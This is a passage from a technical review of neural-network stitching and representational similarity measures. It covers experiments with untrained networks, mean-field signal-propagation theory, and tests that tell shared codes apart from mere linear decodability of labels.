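| Network | Images used for the stitch | Receiver's original task | Result with an untrained sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Digits with matching colours | Digits on random colours | More accurate than the intact receiver |
| ResNet-18 | Plain colours | Grey digits | 100% at every cut |
| ResNet-18 | Grey digits | Plain colours | Worse than with a digit-trained sender, better than with the receiver's own first layers |
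| VGG19 | Digits on random colours | The same | Accuracy falls with depth |
| VGG19 | Digits with matching colours | Digits on random colours | Better than with the receiver's own first layers |
| Small LeNet-like network | Several sets | Grey digits | Failure with some random seeds, success with others |

Stitching succeeds most clearly on images whose class can be identified by colour. When the hybrid has to recognise shapes, accuracy falls as the stitch moves deeper, as Bansal and colleagues also found. The third row shows that a trained sender can do worse than an untrained one. A network can learn to classify plain colours without preserving shapes, whereas random filters still preserve some shape information.

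Smith and colleagues then trained linear probes on untrained ResNet-18 layers, with five random networks for each figure:

| Images | Cut 1 | Cut 2 | Cut 3 | Cut 4 | Cut 5 | Cut 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain colours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grey digits | 97.9% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 82.9% |

In the untrained LeNet-like networks, probe accuracy on digits fell from 95.1% to 86.2% over four cuts. The probe and stitching results therefore broadly agree. Untrained senders stitch well when their labels are easy to decode, and late layers make shapes harder to decode. Smith and colleagues describe the stitch and receiver together as "a complex but fixed probe".

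### Clusters or random dimensions

Labels can become linearly decodable in at least two ways, and the experiments above support them to different degrees. Smith and colleagues favour clustering, in which the examples of each class already lie close together and a linear map only has to move the clusters. Most theorems on random features rely on the other way, in which many random nonlinear units separate classes that no hyperplane could separate in the input.

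The noise experiments support only the first claim. Having many dimensions helps there because random cluster centres are then far apart and almost certainly linearly independent. But the data are clustered by construction, and there are no inputs for a nonlinear layer to transform. Separating ten tight clusters therefore provides little evidence about whether a random network can make photographs of cats and dogs separable.

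Plain colours are also clustered before they reach the network, since each class has a base colour that varies by about 10% from image to image. An untrained network only has to keep the clusters separate, and the perfect probe scores show that ResNet-18 does this at every depth.

The results on grey digits provide some evidence for the second route. The probes reached 98% accuracy on early untrained layers, although most of that was already available from the raw pixels, where a linear classifier usually gets about 92% of MNIST digits right. The improvement must come from nonlinear steps such as ReLU and pooling, because a linear layer could not have made new classes separable. The probe was not simply fitting arbitrary labels, since the training set has 60,000 digits and these layers have a few thousand activations per image.

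Xu and colleagues tested the second route more directly, with artificial data from two four-dimensional subspaces of a 16-dimensional space. In networks with 128 units per layer, both hidden layers allowed perfect linear classification in all five trials, both before and after training. However, the networks had only two hidden layers, and the data were very orderly. For photographs and deep networks, the large penalties that Bansal and colleagues measured suggest that random nonlinear features of ordinary width are not enough to make stitching easy.

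When both networks are trained, the first route may be enough for the rival explanation of stitching, because training a classifier tends to cluster its late representations by class. The second route is more relevant to senders that were not trained on the labels.

### How depth hides the input

Theory about wide random networks gives a reason why late untrained layers are hard to read. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, followed two inputs through a series of fully connected random layers. The weights have variance σ_w²/N, where N is the width of the previous layer, and the biases have variance σ_b². In very wide layers, the correlation between the two inputs' activations changes from layer to layer by a fixed rule. Whether nearby inputs move together or apart depends on the number

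χ = σ_w² · E[ φ′(√q·z)² ],

where φ′ is the slope of the activation function, z is a standard normal number, and q is the variance that a unit's total input settles at. χ is the factor by which a layer multiplies the square of a small difference between two inputs.

If χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, where differences shrink and all inputs eventually produce nearly the same activations. If χ is above 1, it is in the chaotic phase, where small differences grow and the correlation between any two different inputs approaches the same lower value. Two photographs of one cat can then end up as far apart as photographs of a cat and a truck. In both phases, the distances between representations stop reflecting the distances between images. In simulations with tanh units, the activations reached their typical size within about four layers, but the correlations took about 20 layers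 to settle.

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, showed that this process has characteristic depths, which limit how far a signal can travel through a random network. In the notation of *Dropout Universality* (2026), a more recent paper on the same theory, the depth scale in the ordered phase is

ξ = −1/log χ,

and the remaining distinction between inputs shrinks roughly as exp(−l/ξ) after l layers. With χ = 0.9, the depth scale is about 9.5 layers, and 15% of the distinction is left after 18 layers. With χ = 0.99, 83% is left. At χ = 1, the boundary between the phases, the depth scale is infinite. Schoenholz and colleagues found that networks are trainable precisely when information can travel through them, so the random weights with which researchers start training are usually close to this boundary.

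ReLU layers without biases are on the boundary when their weights have variance 2/N, a common choice. Inputs still converge as they pass through these layers, but more slowly. By Cho and Saul's formula, two inputs at right angles are 47° apart after four such layers and 29° after ten.

The networks in the stitching experiments have two features that this calculation omits. One is skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, found that random residual networks also lose the geometry of their inputs, including linear separability, but at a polynomial rate for the common types of unit they studied, rather than the exponential rate of ordinary tanh networks. This slower loss may be why an untrained ResNet-18 still allows 97% accuracy on digits at the fourth cut. Their model has neither convolutions nor batch normalisation,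 so it is only a rough guide to real residual networks.

The other feature is convolution. *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (2018) splits the signal at each layer into waves across the image. The uniform wave, which has the same value everywhere, behaves like the signal in a fully connected network. Every other wave is multiplied by an additional factor λ at each layer, with |λ| below 1. At the boundary between the phases, the uniform wave can pass through any number of layers, but a wave with λ = 0.8 falls to less than 3% of its original strength after 16 layers.

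This predicts the difference between the two rows of Smith and colleagues' probe results. Probes could read a plain colour, which is a uniform signal, perfectly at every cut. Their accuracy fell to 82.9% for the shape of a digit, which depends on spatial structure. The theory is for plain convolutional networks without pooling, so the agreement is only qualitative.

Merging also does not necessarily destroy information. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) objects that papers in this field describe signals as failing to propagate but never define "signal propagation". If two classes differ by a small but consistent amount, a readout with large weights can still separate them. Finding such weights takes more training, and a penalty on large weights can rule them out. Smith and colleagues trained their probes for 20 passes without tuning and note that more training might have revealed greater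 separability. The last layer of ResNet-18 also has only 512 activations, compared with several thousand at the early cuts. Some of the fall to 82.9% may therefore come from fewer features or a poorly trained probe rather than depth itself.

### Untrained transformers and language models

Published stitching experiments with untrained senders seem to be limited to convolutional networks. Researchers have probed untrained transformers, but probes measure how much information a stitch could extract, not whether a receiver could use it.

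In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026), the inputs are numbers n written as digits, and the probes predict properties of n and of a second number T(n) that depends on it. These are the accuracies for two of the easier and two of the harder properties:

| Encoder | Remainder of n divided by 16 | Carry into digit 1 | Leading digit of T(n) | Total carry depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
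| Untrained | 100% | 100% | 85.2% | 90.4% |
| Trained for 2,000 steps | 100% | 100% | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| Trained for 160,000 steps | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.2% |

The easier properties can also be read perfectly from the raw digits, so an untrained encoder only has to preserve them. Training helps with properties that combine several digits. Remainders modulo 8 form separate clusters in both the untrained and trained encoders, but values of the leading digit of T(n) do so only in the trained one. Probes also read remainders with accuracy well above chance from an untrained copy of Pythia-160M, a small language model.

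*Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) likewise found that the benefit of training depends on the property being probed. It probed language models for two properties of geometric problems, P1 and P2, and measured macro-F1, an average over classes that is 1 for a perfect probe. For P2, pretrained models scored 0.718 to 0.739 and untrained ones 0.676 to 0.690. For P1, pretraining raised the score by 0.174 to 0.220. But the untrained models must still have scored at least about 0.46 on P1, compared with 0.372 for a linear classifier on the raw numbers describing each problem. This suggests that random transformer layers can make some nonlinear relations easier to read, as the second route requires.

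*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) trained probes on image encoders to predict properties of a drawn scene, and tested how well they transfer between two visual styles. For CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.34 with pretrained weights and 0.31 with random ones. For ResNet-50, probes transferred better with random weights than with pretrained ones.

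However, these random representations had very few effective dimensions. Their participation ratios, which measure how many directions share the variance, were only 1.9 and 3.8, and most of this variance was linear in the scene's properties. Random features with hundreds of effective dimensions could not have produced these results. The few directions that dominate the activations happen to follow the probed properties, which is closer to what the theory of merging inputs predicts for a deep untrained network.

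## Experiments that distinguish a shared code from linear decodability

At late layers, a stitch trained on task loss between two accurate networks should work whether the networks share a code or merely have linearly decodable labels, so a low penalty there doesn't distinguish the two explanations. The explanations predict different results when the stitch has to do more than produce the right label. A researcher can require the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own activations, check whether its output is typical of the receiver, or read out many tasks instead of one.

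A stitch that passes on only the class can at best deliver the receiver's average activations for that class. It misses all the variation within classes, so under direct matching it can explain at most this share of the variance:

R² ≤ (variance between the class averages) / (total variance).

If the class accounts for 30% of the variance in the receiver's activations, label-passing explains at most 30%, while a full translation would explain nearly all of it. But training tends to cluster late-layer activations by class. If the class accounts for 95% of the variance there, label-passing alone will look like an excellent match. Direct matching is therefore a better test at early and middle layers than near the output.

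Checking whether the stitched activations are typical of the receiving network is a less clear-cut test. A stitch that passes on only labels will often produce unusual activations, because the average of many dog patterns need not resemble the pattern for any one dog. But a stitch between networks with a shared code can also produce unusual activations, because training it on the task loss doesn't constrain it in directions that the tail ignores.

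The most direct comparison is to train readouts for many tasks on each network. If the two networks have only the class in common, the readouts' outputs will match for the class and differ for everything else.

### Direct matching and task-loss matching

In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) to classify CIFAR-10 images. They stitched each block of a network to every block of the same network and of the other networks of its type. They initialized each stitch by direct matching on 100 images, then trained it with task-loss matching for 30 passes through the data. They scored each stitch by dividing the stitched model's accuracy by the receiver's.

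Any reasonable similarity measure should rate a block as most similar to itself. Between two networks of the same design, it should match each block to the one in the same position. The table shows how often this happened. Direct matching can be scored by either the stitched model's accuracy or the remaining distance between the activations.

| Measure | Same ResNet-18 | Same ViT-Ti | Different ResNet-18s | Different ViT-Tis |
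|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

The perfect scores within a network are easy to get because a stitch that changes nothing reproduces a block's activations exactly. Task-loss matching started from the same solutions, but training often gave some other block a higher score than the block itself. Most stitched models were nearly as accurate as the receiver even when the blocks were far apart, so small differences probably decided many of the comparisons. Label-passing predicts such near-ties, since the choice of block hardly matters once the class is easy to read. A code shared by corresponding blocks would not explain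 why distant blocks do equally well.

Direct matching by distance found the corresponding block in a different ResNet 92.5% of the time, which label-passing can hardly explain. If the networks shared only the class, the block with the most readable labels, usually the last, would be the best sender for every receiver block. The common architecture may explain part of the result, though, because even untrained layers of the same kind can have similar kernels. Comparisons between different transformers are harder to interpret, since no measure did well on them. One possible reason is that each block changes its input only slightly, so neighbouring blocks look alike.

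Balogh and Jelasity also checked how well each measure tracks linear-probe accuracy, for instance when they compressed a layer to fewer and fewer dimensions. For direct matching by accuracy, the rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.98 across three image datasets and both architectures. Direct matching therefore responds to changes that matter for the task. But probe accuracy measures how well the class can be linearly decoded, so a method that measured only linear decodability would also have done well on this test.

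### Activations that the receiver would not produce

To find out why task-loss matching gave such odd rankings, Balogh and Jelasity trained a separate detector for each layer. The detector is a complete classifier whose input is the receiver's activations at that layer. If it gives the K classes the scores s₁, …, s_K, the energy of an activation u is

E(u) = −log( exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K) ).

With ten classes, one score of 25 and nine of 0 give an energy of about −25, while ten scores of 0 give about −2.3. Low energy means at least one class has a high score. The detector first learns to classify the receiver's activations. A second round of training pushes the energy below −25 for activations from CIFAR-like images and above −7 for activations from a large set of unrelated images.

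The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the energy separates stitched activations from genuine ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen stitched activation has a higher energy than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the energy does no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means it separates the two groups completely.

With task-loss matching, the AUROC was close to 1 for many pairs of blocks, even though most of the stitched models were very accurate. The main exceptions were early blocks stitched to themselves or to the corresponding block of another network. With direct matching, only inaccurate stitches produced atypical activations. A ResNet with the same grid size throughout behaved similarly, so differences in grid size between layers do not explain these results.

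These results suggest that task-loss matching steers the receiver toward the right class rather than translating activations into roughly what the receiver normally gets. The receiver's tail correctly classifies activations that another network, trained on the same layer, treats as unlike its training data.

However, some stitches from a block to itself also produced atypical activations after training, even though they started as the identity map, which is a perfect translation. A network shares a code with itself, so atypical activations are not evidence that two networks lack a shared code. The detector could also miss label-passing, because it tests each activation separately. If a stitch produced the same genuine dog activation for every photograph of a dog, each one would look normal. Catching this would require comparing how much the stitched and genuine activations vary within a class.

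### Inputs that the sender cannot tell apart

Athanasiadis and colleagues tried an objective between task-loss and direct matching, which they call functional latent alignment. It compares the stitched model with the intact receiver at the joined layer and at every later layer before the output. If uₗ and gₗ are the two models' activations at layer l, training minimises the average over these layers of

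‖uₗ(x) − gₗ(x)‖ / ‖gₗ(x)‖.

The objective uses no labels, and it counts a mismatch once, then again at each later layer that carries it forward.

To test it, they trained a sender on CIFAR-10 images with an added pixel pattern whose colour reveals the class. Without the pattern, the sender is barely better than guessing. The receiver was an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, so both networks could classify the marked images but used different cues. At deep layers, the stitched models still agreed closely with the receiver under every objective, including direct matching. This would be expected if the class accounts for most of the variance at those layers, because a stitch could then reproduce most of the receiver's activations by passing on a label that came from a few coloured pixels.

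Their solution is to train the stitch on images that the sender cannot tell apart from the originals:

1. Take a training image x and compute the sender's representation h(x).
2. Start from random noise and adjust its pixels until the new image x′ has almost the same representation, so that h(x′) ≈ h(x).
3. Train the stitch on x′, using the receiver's own response to x′ as the target.
4. Test the stitched model on ordinary images.

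For the pixel-reading sender, x′ needs little more than the right coloured pixels, and the rest can remain noise. The ordinary receiver is unlikely to respond to such an image as it does to x, so the stitch learns to turn h(x) into the wrong activations and fails on the test images. If both networks are insensitive to the same differences between images, the receiver responds to x′ much as it does to x, and the stitch still learns the right map.

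With this method, agreement for the pixel-reading sender soon fell to chance as the stitch moved deeper. It fell less for a sender trained by self-supervision, and least for one that differed from the receiver only in its starting weights. A control used stitches trained on the new images with the true labels as targets. These worked about as well as ordinary stitches, as expected given that the sender's representations and the labels are nearly unchanged, so the new images preserve the information the sender uses.

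The method also changed an earlier finding about networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause errors. Ordinary stitching had suggested that these robust networks are similar to standard ones. In the new test, two robust networks were the most similar pairing, so similarity seems to depend on how the networks were trained.

This test is closest to the last of the four grades of shared code, that both networks use the same input information. It is strict because the new images start as noise and may look nothing like the photographs the receiver learned from. Two networks could use the same cues in real photographs and still respond differently to these images. A low score is therefore weaker evidence against a shared code than a high score is for one. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity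 to check their results against.

### Stitching without labels

A stitch trained without labels has no information about which classes a task distinguishes, so the decodability of those classes alone gives no reason for it to work. Mai and colleagues trained such stitches between DINOv2 and SigLIP 2. For each image, training made the stitched model's final features match those of the intact receiver. Only then did they use labels, to train a linear classifier on these features. With DINOv2 as sender and the stitch at layer 2, accuracy on the satellite images was:

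| Model | Labels used to train the stitch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stitch trained on the task loss | Yes | 25.1% |
| Stitch trained by direct matching | No | 49.4% |
| Stitch trained to match final features | No | 51.4% |
| Intact DINOv2 with a linear probe | No stitch | 46.7% |
| Intact SigLIP 2 with a linear probe | No stitch | 53.5% |

The stitches also worked when trained without images from the task. Mai and colleagues trained some on 1.1 million general images and tested them at layer 22. Compared with task-specific training, accuracy on the satellite images was less than one percentage point lower. On photographs of animal species, accuracy was slightly higher in one direction and 2.2 points higher in the other.

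This is good evidence that much of what the receiver computes can be predicted from the sender's activations. It shows much more than decoding one set of labels would, and it comes close to the third grade of shared code, the same decodable variables. But the two networks need not represent images with the same geometry. The receiver's activations are a function of the image, so a regression can predict them from any representation that retains enough of the image in a usable form. A large enough set of random features could also suffice, so an untrained sender of the same design would be a useful control.

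These two-layer stitches were not linear, but a separate comparison suggests that this matters little at deeper layers. From layer 10 onwards, linear stitches came within four percentage points of the two-layer ones in both directions. In that comparison, however, both types had a final round of training on the labels.

Translation does not seem to explain all of the success. If a stitch perfectly reproduced the receiver's activations, the stitched model could do no better than the receiver. But after final-feature matching and training on the task, models stitched at layer 22 scored 71.8% and 72.2% on the satellite images, while DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 stitched to themselves scored 69.9% and 68.9%. The researchers conclude that the stitch combines complementary information from the two networks. The sender's quality also matters, since stitches from CLIP, the weakest of the four models they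 tested, did not match the stronger receivers.

Another way to rule out label-passing is to withhold part of the information needed for the answer until the sender has finished, so that the sender cannot pass on a finished answer. *Neural Interoperability Protocols* (Bagheri, 2026) describes such experiments, in which the receiver could still complete the computation from the sender's activations. But Bagheri trained the networks to use a common interface, and the transfer needed no stitch fitted to the pair. The experiments therefore show that networks can learn a shared code when trained to use one, but not whether ordinary training produces one.

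### Agreement across many readouts

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that two common similarity measures, CKA and CCA, compare linear readouts over many tasks at once. Let the rows of H and G be the two networks' representations of the same M images, with each unit's mean subtracted. A task gives every image a target number, and the vector z lists these targets. If the readout maximises its inner product with z, minus a penalty on the squared size of its weights, the best weights for H are proportional to Hᵀz. The two networks' predictions are then proportional to

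HHᵀz and GGᵀz.

The inner product of these predictions measures how well the readouts agree on the task. Now average it over tasks whose targets for different images are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The average is proportional to ‖HᵀG‖², the sum of the squared entries of HᵀG. Dividing by the corresponding values for each network compared with itself gives linear CKA:

CKA = ‖HᵀG‖² / ( ‖HᵀH‖·‖GᵀG‖ ).

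Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds pairs of directions, one in each network's representation, along which the activations correlate most strongly. If the penalty applies to the size of the predictions instead of the weights, the readouts become ordinary least-squares fits. For networks with equal numbers of units, the normalised average agreement then equals the mean squared correlation that CCA finds.

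A small example shows why the choice of penalty matters. Take four images that vary in three ways:

| Image | Animal | Lighting | Pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, day, facing left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat, night, facing right | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Dog, day, facing right | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Dog, night, facing left | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the sender has one unit for the animal and one for the lighting, while the receiver has one for the animal and one for the pose. Readouts from the two networks match perfectly for the animal and have nothing else in common. Both CKA and the mean squared canonical correlation are 0.5.

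If we make the animal unit three times as strong in both networks, CKA rises to 0.99 but CCA stays at 0.5. CKA rises, even though the information in the networks has not changed, because a penalty on the weights favours tasks that depend on strong features. High CKA at a late layer may therefore show little more than that both networks cluster their inputs by class.

The average also includes many tasks of no practical interest, since uncorrelated targets resemble the random labellings in Cover's theorem. Harvey and colleagues fit and compare the readouts on the same images, so the result does not measure decodability on new inputs. They also give formulas for the tasks on which two networks agree most and least. In the example, the networks agree most about the animal and do not agree at all on some tasks, such as reading the lighting.

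Procrustes distance, the distance that remains between two representations after the best rotation or reflection, is a stricter measure of similarity than average agreement between readouts. Harvey and colleagues proved that if this distance is small, with suitable scaling, the readouts must be similar on average. But readouts can be similar on average even when the Procrustes distance is large, if the differences between the networks are spread over many dimensions.

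### From agreement to stitching error

The bound on stitching error in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* grows with E, the mean squared distance by which the best linear stitch misses the receiver's activations. In terms of the two networks' kernels, this distance is

E = Σⱼ ηⱼ·( 1 − Σᵢ cᵢⱼ² ).

Here ηⱼ is the j-th eigenvalue of the receiver's kernel, and cᵢⱼ is the inner product between the sender's i-th eigenfunction and the receiver's j-th. The bracketed term is the part of the receiver's j-th eigenfunction that no linear readout of the sender can recover. Important parts of the receiver's representation get more weight because they have larger eigenvalues.

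In the example with equally strong units, the sender has no information about the pose, so E is half of the receiver's variance. A stitch can still work perfectly if the receiver's tail uses only the animal. Tripling the strength of the animal unit reduces E to a tenth of the variance and CKA is 0.99, but the stitch fails completely if the tail has to output the pose. Strong alignment guarantees a good stitch only when the information the stitch misses has little effect on the tail's output.

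### From coarse labels to the whole image

Tasks of increasing detail lie between a single set of labels and all possible readouts. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) compares representations by how much information a chosen family of predictors can use. Usable information is how much access to the representation lowers the best loss those predictors can reach. With ten equally common classes, the lowest cross-entropy loss without the representation is log 10, or about 2.3. If the best linear readout has a loss of 0.3, the representation contains about 2.0 nats of linearly usable information about the class.

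They prove that the extra loss from stitching has a similar meaning. It equals

max( 0, loss of the best stitched model − loss of the intact receiver ),

which is the usable information about the labels that the receiver's representation adds to the sender's. The allowed predictors here are the receiver's tail on its own and the tail behind any permitted stitch. A perfect stitch thus shows that the receiver's own representation offers its tail no advantage on this task. The result concerns only the labels, so it supports the cautious reading of stitching.

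Almudévar and Ortega recommend stitching in both directions, because one representation may contain everything the other does and more. In their experiments, the two directions often gave different results. But stitching in both directions does not rule out label-passing, since labels can be read from the representations of both models if both are accurate classifiers.

Testing with more detailed labels is more informative. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes that form 20 broader groups. Almudévar and Ortega froze networks trained on the 100 classes and trained new output layers for the 20 groups. With rare exceptions, pairs of layers scored at least as high on the groups as on the individual classes. Two networks can therefore appear similar on a coarse task but differ on a finer one. The most detailed task is to reconstruct the whole image. Networks that pass this test in both directions contain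 the same information about the image, although they may arrange it differently.

They also compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained networks. They measured representational similarity as the share of variance that direct matching explains, in the worse of the two directions. When this share was close to 1, the stitched models almost always kept more than 95% of the receiver's accuracy, but they often did equally well when it was low. Label-passing predicts this pattern, which appears in many supervised image classifiers. Translating only the features relevant to the task would produce the same pattern, so the survey does not show that the networks have only labels in common.

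### The same readouts from differently organised units

Two networks can agree on a wide range of readouts and still organise their units differently. To produce such a difference, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026, *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*) trained 40 small convolutional networks on handwritten digits. For half of them, they added a loss that made hidden units that prefer the same digit respond more alike. Both groups of 20 had an accuracy of about 98.5%.

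To describe the organisation of a network, they represent each unit as a point according to its responses to the images. Units that respond alike are close together, so the points may form separate clusters or one continuous cloud. Gromov–Wasserstein similarity compares the distances within two such clouds. These are the average scores relative to the ordinary networks, along with accuracy on heavily blurred digits:

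| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with clustered units |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

CKA and the Procrustes measure hardly changed, even though the organisation of the units changed a great deal. In the clustered networks, units that preferred the same digit were also more strongly connected to each other, and the sets of units that different digits depended on overlapped less.

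CKA's failure to detect this is not surprising, because CKA ignores rotations, which can turn units that each respond mainly to one digit into units that respond to several. The experiment shows that high CKA does not imply the strictest grade of shared code, in which networks have the same units, but the two groups may still have had nearly the same geometry. The difference on blurred digits is more relevant to whether the networks use the same information, because it concerns their behaviour on new inputs. However, this difference is only 3.6 percentage points, and the additional loss may have reduced robustness in some other way.

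Bertram and colleagues also found that in recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex, a well-chosen 5% of the neurons scored nearly as high as possible on CKA and several other measures when compared with the full population. For CKA, even a random selection came close. Such scores are therefore weak evidence about what the remaining 95% contribute.
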